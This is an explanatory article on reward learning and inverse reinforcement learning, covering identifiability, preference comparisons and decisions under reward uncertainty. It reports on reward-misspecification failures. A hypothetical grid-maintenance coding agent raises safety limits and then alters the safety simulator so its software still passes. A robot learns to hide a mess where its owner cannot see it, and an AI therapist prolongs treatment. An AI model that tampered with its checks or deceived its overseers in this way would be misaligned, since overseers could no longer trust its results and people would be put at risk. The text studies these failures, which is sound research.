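Theorem 2 in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* covers the case where people choose this way, with correct estimates, but the learner uses the standard model. The two recordings in each pair are single steps from the same starting state. The starting state's reward cancels out, so the person's choice depends only on the values of the two states that follow. The learner mistakes the difference between these values for a difference in reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the climbing example, the learner would conclude that the reward for a day on the slope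 is 98 higher than for a day at base camp.

According to Theorem 3, a system that maximises this learned reward stays on the slope whenever

M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²).

For ε = 0.01, the right side is about 1.01, so the summit doesn't have to be especially rewarding. With longer recordings, the learner infers a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value, but Marklund and colleagues expect the same failure.

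A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can avoid this error. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under their assumptions, it recovers a reward function that correctly expresses the person's preferences even if the person has false beliefs about the environment. It also works if people judge only the reward in the recording, since it can then set every value to 0. Marklund and Van Roy tested the learner on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through one wall and re-enter through the opposite one. The learner recovered the same reward function from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons from each to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both recordings in a pair ended in the same state, because the values then cancelled out.

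A good practical example of conflation comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, on which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent with a learned reward function in 2018. The agent had to climb a ladder and get a key to finish the level, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs, which suggests that the function rewarded progress as if it were the goal. Finishing the level would have ended the game and any further reward, whereas the agent could stay on the ladder indefinitely.

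Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever a highly rewarding state is hard to revisit and an unrewarding step towards it is easy to repeat. They imagine an AI therapist for people who compulsively wash their hands. Treatment often begins with the patient resisting the urge for a minute, then for longer. A system that had learned to value these short successes might keep producing them forever, because a cured patient would no longer need a therapist. A company would probably notice and fix this fault, but others might remain. Theorem 2 applies to any environment with finitely many states, but Theorems 1 and 3, which show that a system gets stuck, cover only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues also think their definition of conflation is too strict to hold exactly in practice.

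### How much would a designer have to specify?

If developers can fix each fault as they find it, perhaps they could also specify a safe reward function by giving enough information in advance. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much information developers would need to give. In their model, a designer has a true reward function over outcomes, where an outcome can be a whole future history of the world. The designer gives the agent a proxy reward function before anyone knows which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

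Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two hypothetical robots. The first knows nothing about its environment or its designer's wishes, so it will probably fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but harmless. The second understands its environment perfectly but maximises an arbitrary reward function, so it might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. The researchers assume that the second robot performs much worse than the first, and call an agent's performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between theirs.

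Their Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the information about the true reward that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. Let *v* be the threshold and let *u* be the average true reward from maximising the best arbitrary reward function, plus half its standard deviation. Let *p* be the probability that a capable agent could produce a given outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome makes this highest. Then

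bits needed ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))].

The part in square brackets grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The factor 1/p is needed because a safe outcome only helps if the agent can reach it. If the agent could reach each outcome in only one environment in a thousand, the designer would have to identify about a thousand safe outcomes to have a good chance of including one the agent can reach.

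For example, if *v* is 0.5 and *u* is 0.001, the part in brackets is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the designer has to supply at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot of information about human preferences, but not obviously an impossible amount. Marklund and colleagues reach a far higher figure for an agent that maintains software, because they suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer would need millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem's bound is on the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, rather than to describe one in full. The two amounts are similar only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

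The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good provides no evidence about any other. Real preferences are not like that, so Theorem 2 divides outcomes into known categories. All outcomes in a category have the same reward, and rewards are independent between categories. The formula stays the same, except that *p* is now the probability that the agent can reach some outcome in a category. If this probability is one in a thousand instead of one in a billion, the minimum in the example falls from 4 billion bits to 4,000.

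Marklund and colleagues doubt that generalisation would help this much. They expect an agent to be able to reach either all of a set of similar outcomes or none of them. A category would then be no easier to reach than a single outcome in it, and the minimum would stay at 4 billion. This is plausible for narrow categories, but a category such as "the power stays on and nobody gets hurt" contains very different histories, and a capable agent could probably bring about at least one of them in most environments. The theorem takes the categories as given, so we can't use it to work out how broad they are.

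In the paper's example of a catastrophe, a coding agent has to reduce power cuts on an electricity grid and pass regular safety simulations. Most of the power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading gets too high, so the agent raises the limits that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. Both steps improve its proxy reward, but together they make a severe blackout more likely. An agent that knew less about the grid could not have done this. Marklund and colleagues also prove that if the agent's ability to optimise is limited by the right amount, optimising a proxy that contains very little information can do better than following an uninformed policy, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The proof does not show how to find the right limit.

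The minimum applies only to a proxy that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. A designer who could answer questions later would not have to plan for every environment in advance. For example, if the grid agent proposed raising the sensor limits, someone could tell it not to.

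## What further evidence or assumptions narrow down the reward?

A survey of school-leavers' choices can't show whether they go to university because they enjoy studying or because they want a later career, however many people take part. An observer could use another kind of evidence, such as choices made under different conditions or comparisons between recordings of behaviour. The observer could also make an assumption about the reward, which shrinks the feasible set as evidence does but may exclude the true reward.

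### The same rewards under different conditions

In the survey, 73.1 percent of school-leavers went to university, which showed that university was worth 1 more to them overall than a job. Their discount factor was 0.9. If a second group has the same rewards but cares less about the future, with a discount factor of 0.5, the three explanations that fitted the first group equally well make different predictions about the second.

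| | Studying | Later life as a graduate | Share at university, discount factor 0.9 | Share at university, discount factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys studying | 1 | 0 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Studies for the career | −8 | 10 | 73.1% | 4.7% |
| Studies despite the career | 5.5 | −5 | 73.1% | 95.3% |

Each group provides one equation for the two unknown rewards, so together the groups determine both. A reform that gave only half of graduates a graduate career would have a similar effect, because it would also change how much the later reward counts.

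Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this for entropy-regularised experts. If two experts have the same reward function but different discount factors or sufficiently different environments, their policies determine the reward up to a constant. The constant remains unknown because adding the same number to every reward changes neither policy. Observing the second expert therefore removes the ambiguity due to potential shaping, which is the main ambiguity left by a single expert.

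The result still depends on assuming that both groups want the same things. Suppose nobody in either group cares about a graduate career, but the first group enjoys studying and the second is indifferent to it. Half of the second group then goes to university. An observer who assumes identical rewards solves x + 0.9y = 1 and x + 0.5y = 0, and wrongly concludes that studying is worth −1.25 and the career 2.5, which would make the career their only reason to study.

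Rules that restrict the expert can also hide information about the reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) gives the example of an expert with two options, worth 0 and 2, who may choose the second at most 75 percent of the time. The expert would choose it 88 percent of the time without the rule, so the rule holds the rate at 75 percent, as it would if the second option were worth 20. The observer learns only that the second option is worth at least log 3, or about 1.1, more than the first. Watching the same expert without the rule would reveal the exact difference.

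### Checking whether two environments differ enough

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows how to calculate whether the "sufficiently different" condition holds. The reward functions that fit one expert's behaviour have one free value per state. With two experts, there are two such sets of values, and both must produce the same reward for every action in every state. This gives a system of linear equations with one equation per state-action pair and two unknowns per state.

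The equations determine the reward up to a constant exactly when their matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others. It cannot reach 2|S| because the equations never determine the constant.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states, A and B, and two actions. Each step in B earns 1 and each step in A earns 0. In the first environment, both actions lead to A with probability 0.75. In the second, they lead to A with probability 0.25, except that action 1 taken in A raises this probability by a small amount β. With a discount factor of 0.9, the matrix is:

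| | First environment, A | First environment, B | Second environment, A | Second environment, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In A, action 1 | 0.325 | −0.225 | 0.775 − 0.9β | −0.675 + 0.9β |
| In A, action 2 | 0.325 | −0.225 | 0.775 | −0.675 |
| In B, action 1 | −0.675 | 0.775 | −0.225 | 0.325 |
| In B, action 2 | −0.675 | 0.775 | −0.225 | 0.325 |

The required rank is 3. If β is 0, the first two rows are identical and so are the last two, so the rank is only 2 and the condition fails. This is expected, because the actions then have no effect in either environment and the expert chooses at random whatever its reward for B. If β is positive, the first two rows differ by (0, 0, −0.9β, 0.9β), which is not a linear combination of the other rows, so the rank is 3 and the condition holds.

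The result holds for any positive β, but when β is small, an observer may need a very large number of choices to identify the reward. If β is 0.01 and the bonus for randomness has a weight of 1, an expert who likes B chooses action 1 in A about 49.8 percent of the time, and an expert with the opposite rewards chooses it about 50.2 percent of the time. An observer would need around 200,000 choices to tell them apart reliably, and with fewer could easily get the sign of the reward wrong.

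The mistake would matter in a third environment, where A always leads to B and an agent in B can choose whether to stay. The true expert would stay 66 percent of the time, but a system with the reversed reward would stay only 36 percent.

The test can also pass by accident when the observer estimates the transition probabilities from a limited sample. Even if β is 0, its estimate will almost never be exactly 0, so the rank will come out as 3. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter version for estimated probabilities, which requires the matrix to be further from a lower rank than estimation error could explain.

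Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how different two environments are. In each environment, the reward changes produced by potential shaping leave the expert's choices the same and form a linear subspace. Both subspaces contain the constant reward changes. The second principal angle is the smallest angle between the subspaces once those shared changes are set aside, and it measures how sharply the two experts' choices narrow down the reward. In the example, this angle approaches zero as β does.

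Their Theorem 3.10 covers a learned reward under which both experts are nearly optimal. If θ is the second principal angle, a policy trained on this reward in any new environment falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

(error in the original environments) / sin²(θ/2).

With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards no larger than the weight on randomness, the constant in the published bound includes a factor of 4¹² × e²⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁵. This is a worst case, and the method worked much better in a simulated grid where wind pushed the experts north in one environment and east in the other. As the wind got stronger, the angle grew, and the learned rewards transferred better to a grid with a south wind.

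### When the reward needn't be fully known

Many environments contain something the expert can't influence, such as the weather. Rolland and colleagues call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its present value. They prove that with such a variable, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward up to a constant. A farmer's choices may show how much a dry harvest is worth, but not whether the farmer enjoys sunshine for its own sake, because the weather will be the same whatever the farmer does.

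For the same reason, a system that acts for the farmer doesn't need to know about this enjoyment unless the system can change the weather. More generally, Rolland and colleagues show that rewards inferred from two environments lead to optimal behaviour in a third if and only if watching an expert in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. This condition can also be checked by comparing the ranks of two matrices.

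One test of the condition used a grid with 400 states, where the wind direction was exogenous. Four experts with different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal agent for new patterns, although the reward was still not identified. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed for identification. The inferred reward still predicted the firm's behaviour correctly when shocks to its productivity became much larger.

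The requirement is much stricter if the reward has to transfer exactly to all slightly different environments, with any safety limits. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove in their 2023 paper that the observer must then know the reward up to a constant. Approximate transfer is easier. Their later paper shows that if possible rewards lie within a known range, a reward learned from one expert works nearly as well in environments that are similar enough. This result assumes that rewards depend only on states and actions, which excludes the trades between an action's outcomes that made small changes damaging in the previous section.

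### Choosing the experiments

An observer who can choose the expert's environments can learn about the reward faster. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish what such an observer could learn from what no experiment can reveal. They study an expert who always acts optimally and whose rewards depend only on the state.

The first kind of ambiguity is called experimental. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest path to a place x. It might also like another place, y, but not enough to make a detour. The experimenter can test this by building walls that put x at least 11 steps away and leave y at most 4 steps away. If the agent then goes to y, y is also rewarding.

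The other kind of ambiguity is representational. For example, adding a constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change optimal behaviour in any environment. Amin and Singh compare a change of scale to measuring rewards in cents instead of dollars. Experiments also can't rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything.

If the experimenter can choose any transition probabilities, a short procedure removes all experimental ambiguity. In the first stage, the agent chooses between the two states in each of a series of pairs. Each experiment can test many pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same method finds the worst state.

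In the second stage, the experimenter offers the agent gambles. Suppose the worst room is worth 0, the right-hand room 1 and the best room 10. An agent in the right-hand room can either stay there or accept a gamble between the best room and the worst. It accepts a 50 percent chance of the best room, then 25 percent, then 12.5 percent, but refuses 6.25 percent. The value of the right-hand room therefore lies between 6.25 and 12.5 percent of the way from the worst room to the best. Repeatedly halving this interval brings the estimate as close as we like to the true value of 10 percent. The experimenter can do this for every state at once, so about 30 experiments are enough to estimate the values of 1,000 states to within a thousandth of the range.

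Few experimenters have this much control, and demonstrations may be hard to collect. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers an observer who must choose from a fixed list of environments. The algorithm first goes through the list to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the expert's choices would reveal most about what is still uncertain. In experiments, it learned equally transferable rewards from as few as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed. The guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows how random the expert is.

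The observer still has to assume that the expert is rational, because neither these experiments nor any other record of behaviour can show whether it is.

### One expert with a deadline

Data from a single environment can sometimes be as varied as data from several if the expert has limited time. With one step left, the expert cares only about the next reward, but with ten steps left, the expert also cares about where that step leads. If the reward function doesn't change over time, comparing the expert's choices at different times can separate immediate rewards from later ones.

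Kim and colleagues published a test in 2021 for when behaviour identifies the reward in deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues restate and extend it. If every state is reachable, and two loops from the starting state back to itself have lengths with no common factor greater than 1, the reward can be identified up to a constant with a long enough deadline.

For example, suppose A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. The expert can return to A in two steps or three, and a deadline of seven steps is enough. The worker who alternates between day and night shifts fails the test, because every loop has an even length. If the worker could sometimes do two day shifts in a row, there would be a loop of length 1, and the observer could work out which kind of shift is better.

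Cao and colleagues extend the result to environments where outcomes are partly random, provided that the expert's actions are varied enough to separate all possible next states. The observer must also know the deadline and any reward for the final state. If the worker gets tired and enjoys the last shifts less, the reward function isn't constant, as the method assumes, and the inference is wrong.

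### Comparing recordings

Another option is to ask people which of two recordings they prefer. If they judge by total reward and make Boltzmann-rational mistakes, the log-odds of choosing one recording over the other equal β times the difference between the recordings' total rewards. With enough repetitions, an observer who knows β can measure this difference exactly. If people never made mistakes, their choices would reveal only which total is larger.

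Skalse and colleagues work out what remains unknown in each case, given unlimited comparisons.

| What the person compares | Mistakes | What remains unknown about the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of any length | Boltzmann-rational | Only impossible transitions |
| Whole episodes | Boltzmann-rational | Shaping that changes every total equally, and unreachable transitions |
| Recordings of any length | None | The scale and impossible transitions, and in some environments more |
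| Gambles between whole episodes | None | The scale, shaping that changes every total equally, and unreachable transitions |

Short recordings are informative because they can isolate a single step. Suppose a school-leaver compares a recording of studying with one of starting work, and β is 1. Someone who enjoys studying chooses the studying recording 73.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.03 percent for someone who studies only for the career and 99.6 percent for someone who studies despite the career. Repeating this comparison enough times distinguishes these three motives, which a survey of a million real decisions could not do.

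This works only if people ignore what happens after the recording ends. If they judge by bootstrapped return, they add the value of the later career, and all three choose studying 73.1 percent of the time. The comparison then gives no more information than the original survey did. For the first row of the table, people must also be able to compare a single step with an empty recording, which is worth exactly 0, and that question would probably mean little to most people.

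The advantage of noisy comparisons also depends heavily on the type of noise. Suppose a person makes the wrong choice 10 percent of the time, however large the gap in reward between the two options. They choose a prize over a guaranteed reward of 1 in 90 percent of comparisons, whether the prize is worth 1.5 or 3. Their mistakes contain no information about the size of the gap, but an observer who assumes Boltzmann-rational mistakes with β = 1 will calculate a gap of log 9, or about 2.2, in both cases.

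The observer may be able to detect this error. If the person also chooses the certain reward over nothing in 90 percent of comparisons, the Boltzmann-rational model predicts that they will choose the prize over nothing in 98.8 percent, but the actual figure would be 90 percent. Checks like this can rule out some wrong models but can't identify the right one.

Choices between gambles can show how much someone values a prize even if they make no mistakes. If someone is indifferent between a certain reward of 1 and a one-in-three chance of the prize, the prize is worth 3 to them. Amin and Singh's second stage uses the same idea, with actions in place of answers. This idea assumes that people weigh gambles by their average reward, so a cautious person would seem to value the prize less than they do.

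Skalse and colleagues show that combining two data sources always reduces ambiguity about the reward if each rules out reward functions that the other doesn't. But most of the sources they study leave similar ambiguity within one environment, so they suggest collecting data from several environments.

### When the judge sees only part of what happened

People who compare recordings may not see everything that matters. Suppose a robot can either clean up a mess, which is worth 10 to its owner, or push it under a cupboard, which is worth −5. The owner sees only a picture of a clean floor. If they believe there is a 90 percent chance that the robot cleaned up the mess, they would value the picture at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5.

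A learner that assumes the owner saw everything will conclude that both actions are worth 8.5. If hiding the mess is quicker, the learner will prefer it. More comparisons of the same pictures would only make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

A learner that knows what the owner believes can do better. It can infer that the two rewards *c* and *h*, for cleaning and hiding, satisfy

0.9c + 0.1h = 8.5.

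This is still one equation with two unknowns, so rewards of 8.5 for both cleaning and hiding remain possible. The ambiguity resembles successor redistribution, since only an average over hidden outcomes affects the owner's choices. But suppose the owner of another house, which has larger cupboards, thinks cleaning and hiding are equally likely and values the same picture at 2.5. Then 0.5c + 0.5h = 2.5, and the two equations together give the correct rewards of 10 for cleaning and −5 for hiding.

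Variation in beliefs helps narrow down the reward here, as variation in discount factors did for the school-leavers. It also requires an accurate model of those beliefs. If the learner's model puts the owner's confidence in the first house at 80 percent, the inferred rewards will be 12.5 and −7.5. That error is harmless because cleaning still ranks higher. If the model puts the confidence at 50 percent in both houses, the equations contradict each other, which at least reveals that something is wrong. Showing the owner the inside of the cupboard would remove the need to model their beliefs.

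### Restricting the form of the reward

When more evidence is unavailable, researchers often restrict what the reward can depend on, commonly to the state alone. Cao and colleagues show that, under this restriction, a single entropy-regularised expert in a deterministic environment identifies the reward up to a constant if all the states are linked. Two states are linked directly if the expert can choose between them from the same state, or indirectly through a chain of direct links.

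If a vault can be entered only through an anteroom with no other exit, an expert in the anteroom never chooses between the vault and another room. The observer therefore learns the value of the whole trip but not how to divide it between the two rooms. If the anteroom also had a door to a third room, the expert's choice there would show how the vault compares with that room.

Rolland and colleagues point out that assuming the reward depends only on the state requires the same condition on the environment as observing a second expert with a different discount factor. The assumption can therefore replace the second expert, although only the second expert provides new evidence. The assumption is partly testable, because for many policies, no state-only reward fits. But a state-only reward can fit by coincidence even when the true reward depends on actions.

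Economists often assume instead that they know the reward of one reference action in every state. This gives one equation per state, which fixes all the free values, so the observer can calculate every other reward. The difficulty is choosing the reference rewards correctly. Suppose a firm can keep a machine or replace it. Replacing a new machine costs 5, because the firm can resell it, while replacing a worn machine costs 8. If an economist assumes that replacement costs 5 in both cases, the reference reward for the worn machine is wrong.

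If new machines become worn after one period and the discount factor is 0.9, the economist can fit the firm's choices perfectly while underestimating the reward of running a new machine by 2.7 and overestimating the reward of running a worn one by 0.3. These errors cancel as long as machines wear at the same rate. If a manufacturer introduces a machine that never wears out, the economist will underestimate the reward of running it by 2.7 in every period.

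A third approach is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features. In the firm example, where the exogenous shocks made the full reward unidentifiable, Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward to sales, existing capital and new investment. Two environments were then enough to determine all three weights exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) give a test for when one environment is enough. Roughly, it requires that no combination of the features look like potential shaping or like the penalty for breaking a safety rule. These tests can show whether the chosen features leave only one possible reward, but not whether any features are missing.

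Researchers could also assume that the table of rewards for each state and action has low rank, meaning that each state's rewards are a weighted sum of a few shared patterns. With 100 states and 4 actions, a table of rank 1 has 103 free numbers instead of 400. But the assumption doesn't guarantee a unique reward. In an environment where actions have no effect on what happens next, any reward that depends only on the state has rank 1, and none of these rewards affects the expert's choices.

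### Rules that pick one answer

Some methods leave the feasible set unchanged and pick one reward function from it. Ng and Russell's rule, which Amin and Singh extend to several environments, favours rewards that make the expert's actions much better than the alternatives. It also subtracts a penalty of λ times the size of each reward to encourage sparse rewards, which are mostly zero.

In the three-room building, suppose the expert always goes right and rewards must lie between −10 and 10. The rule then maximises the gap between the right-hand room and the better of the other two, minus the penalty. The answer depends on λ:

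| Penalty λ | Left room | Right room | Third room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expert's behaviour is the same in every row, so the differences between rows come only from the observer's choice of λ. Amin and Singh tried ten values of λ on each of 100 mazes, where one place had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. Even the best result from a single maze was off by more than 5 in at least one place.

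Preferring small rewards also tends to favour explanations based on immediate rewards, even if people are working towards something later. The school-leavers' choices require x + 0.9y = 1, where *x* is the reward for studying and *y* the reward for the career. The smallest rewards that fit are 1 for studying and 0 for the career, because a later reward is discounted and would have to be larger to have the same effect. A prior that favours small rewards has the same tendency, but a Bayesian learner would keep some probability on the alternatives.

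### Situations outside all the evidence

If the third room is inaccessible in every building where the expert is observed, we can't learn the room's reward from the expert's choices. Similarly, the active learning algorithm can't learn the reward of a state that is unreachable in every environment on its list. With enough data, it can still learn everything about the reward that those environments allow.

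Comparisons can provide information about transitions that behaviour can't, because a person can judge a recording of something the expert could never do. Someone could film the inside of the third room before bricking up the door, or make a realistic simulation of it. This is why the comparisons in the first row of the comparison table leave only impossible transitions undetermined, while behaviour leaves all unreachable ones undetermined. But somebody has to think of making the recording, and the person judging it has to understand what it shows.

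If no comparison includes the third room either, only an assumption can connect it to the evidence, such as a list of features it shares with the other rooms. Two observers with different lists could fit the same data and still disagree about the reward in the third room. They would disagree until someone opened the door, showed the expert inside, or found a comparison that included the room.

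## How should a system act when several rewards still fit?

Sometimes a system has to act before anyone can narrow down the reward further. Suppose the robot has one episode left, and two reward functions fit its log. Both give 0 for the left room and 1 for the right room, but the first gives 0 for the third room and the second gives 20. The odds are 16 to 1 in favour of the first, as in the earlier example with a simplicity prior. Whether the robot should open the third door depends on its rule for making decisions under uncertainty.

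### Three rules for one door

A robot that averages over the two reward functions expects a reward of 20/17, or about 1.18, from the third room, so it opens the door. A robot that guards against the worst case compares the lowest reward it could get in each room, which is 1 in the right-hand room and 0 in the third, so it goes right.

A robot might also be able to ask someone who knows what is in the third room. If the room holds 20, the robot opens the door, and otherwise it goes right and gets 1. On average it earns (16 × 1 + 1 × 20)/17 = 36/17, or about 2.12. Without asking, it can average at most 1.18, so the answer is worth up to 0.94.

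| Rule | What the robot does | What the rule needs from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Opens the third door | The odds between the functions |
| Worst case | Goes right | Only a list of the functions to consider |
| Ask first | Asks if the question costs less than 0.94 | The odds, to judge whether the question is worth its cost |

The averaging robot opens the door only if the probability of the reward of 20 is above 1/20. At 1/21 it would go right, but an answer would still be worth 0.90. A small error in the prior can therefore reverse the robot's choice while hardly affecting whether it should ask.

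The worst-case robot ignores how likely each reward is, so it would go right even if a reward of 20 were a thousand times as likely as 0. It would also never give up any reward for an answer, because in the worst case it would learn that the third room is empty and end up with 1 minus the reward it gave up.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers who write a reward function by hand usually have particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the written function as evidence of what its designers want, and interpret it in light of the environment they wrote it for.

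"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer called Alice, who builds a robot that has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so her reward function contains no sensible penalty for lava. A robot that takes the function literally may drive straight into lava. But the value the function gives to lava has no effect on the robot's behaviour on grass and dirt, so it isn't evidence of what Alice wants.

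The formal model resembles Boltzmann-rational choice. The probability that a designer writes a function w̃ when the true reward is w is proportional to

exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment).

Suppose a designer writes rewards of 0, 1 and 0 for the three rooms in a building where the third door is bricked up. The third reward has no effect on the robot's behaviour, so the designer is equally likely to write 0 whether the room's true reward is 0 or 20. The odds between those two values therefore stay at their prior value. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the set of possible true rewards can also be wider than the set of functions the designer could have written.

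Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a simulated grid. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. Lava appeared only in the test maps, where it covered 5 percent of each map. When the robot had a detector for each kind of terrain, inverse reward design reliably kept it out of the lava. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about a new terrain: one read it as the target and the other as grass. The robot went to a target that both sensors detected.

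In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 measurements of each square. It still did about as well when the designer had fitted the reward directly to these measurements. Every method did worse when the robot first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake lava for the target before considering the reward.

The robot in these tests planned for the worst reward function in a sample from its posterior. Averaging would have used only the mean reward for lava and ignored how uncertain that reward was. But a robot that plans for the worst case also avoids pleasant surprises, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer further questions would be key to solving this problem.

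Worst-case planning also depends on where each reward function has its zero point. Suppose we subtract the third room's reward from every room's reward in each of the robot's two reward functions.

| | Right-hand room | Third room |
|---|---|---|
| Third room empty, original | 1 | 0 |
| Third room holds 20, original | 1 | 20 |
| Third room empty, shifted | 1 | 0 |
| Third room holds 20, shifted | −19 | 0 |

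The worst case is now −19 in the right-hand room and 0 in the third, so the robot opens the third door. If the robot has recorded a reward of 1 in the right-hand room, that record rules out the shifted version. But if it inferred the rewards from an expert's choices, both versions fit equally well, because the shift adds the same amount to every option. The researchers therefore had to choose a reference point, and in their tests, giving the average behaviour from training a reward of 0 worked best.

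### Minimising the worst-case regret

Regret depends only on differences between options, so shifting the zero point does not affect it. If the robot goes right, its regret is 19 if the third room holds 20 and 0 otherwise. If it opens the third door, its regret is 1 if the room is empty and 0 otherwise. A robot that minimises its worst-case regret therefore opens the door, whereas one that maximises its worst-case reward goes right. Minimising worst-case regret also ignores the odds, so the robot would open the door even if the odds were a million to one against finding anything.

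*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) generalises this approach to any task with a measurable loss, such as regret in a new environment or prediction error. The method finds each option's largest loss over all the rewards in the feasible set, and chooses the option for which this is smallest. If even that loss is unacceptable, the system needs more evidence.

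This improves on the yes-or-no test of whether a data source is sufficient for a task. Suppose action A is worth 1 under one reward function and 0.99 under another, while action B is worth 0 and 1. The best action differs, so the data fail the test, but choosing A never loses more than 0.01. (Lazzati and Metelli suggest choosing A and B with equal probability in such a case, but that would lose 0.5 if the first function were true.)

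In one experiment, a simulated person, Alice, cares about three kinds of object on a three-lane road. The algorithm has to predict how much more she would value always steering right than always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. Six pieces of evidence about her preferences are consistent with any value from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm predicts the midpoint, 0.20, and can be wrong by at most 0.82. A method that used an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

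The reward estimate with the smallest worst-case error may not itself fit the evidence. For example, if two reward functions fit, and one gives the third room 0 while the other gives it 20, an estimate of 10 is off by 10 in either case, but neither function gives that value.

### Averaging without a preferred prior

In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), Lazzati and Metelli favour averaging as a compromise between picking any reward that fits and minimising the worst-case regret. They prove that a system minimises its average regret by planning with the average reward. The best possible value under each reward does not depend on what the system does, so minimising average regret means maximising the average value of the system's policy. Because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, this average equals the policy's value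 under the average reward.

Averaging over the rewards that still fit requires a prior, and even a uniform prior over rewards may favour some policies before anyone has observed the expert. Suppose one door leads to a single prize and another leads to a room with two prizes, of which the agent can take one. If all three prizes are equally likely to be the best, an optimal agent chooses the second door two times in three.

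Lazzati and Metelli construct priors that give equal weight to every policy the expert might have, then average over the rewards that still fit. For an expert who always acts optimally, the average is 1 for the action the expert takes in each visited state and 0 for the other actions. In unvisited states, their algorithm gives every action the same reward. For a soft-optimal expert with policy π, the average is log π(a | s), which Rawat and Rust called a trivial estimator of the reward.

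A system that plans with this average tries to repeat the expert's actions. In one simulation with reversed controls, pressing the left arrow moved the agent right. The system still tried to press the same arrows as the expert in the squares the expert had visited. This is a poor response if the expert was pressing the arrows to get somewhere.

A prior that is neutral between policies can still favour one explanation of the expert's behaviour. Here, the average reward is the one in Armstrong and Mindermann's "greedy" explanation, in which people want to do exactly what they do. Optimising this reward gives optimal behaviour in the expert's own environment, but is not guaranteed to do so elsewhere. The prior may also no longer weight policies equally in a new environment.

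### Calculating a posterior over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007 with a method that draws sample reward functions from the posterior. It has to solve the planning problem again and again, which is feasible only in small environments. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by first learning a distribution over the values of actions. The reward then follows from

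R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. Calculating rewards from action values takes one step, whereas the reverse requires solving the planning problem.

In tests on 100 random grids of 64 squares, with five short demonstrations in each, the 90 percent intervals from a method called QVIRL contained the true reward in 90.1 percent of states. The figure was 88.8 percent for a slower sampling method and 52.1 percent for an earlier fast method. QVIRL also learned to play two Atari games from raw pixels.

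The grids allow a direct comparison of averaging and caution. The cautious policies in the table maximise average reward over the worst tenth of cases in the posterior. Scores are scaled so that, under the true reward, a random policy gets 0 and the best policy gets 100. In the last two columns, both methods use the sampling method's posterior.

| Method and rule | True reward | Average over the posterior | Worst tenth of the posterior |
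|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Sampling, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |

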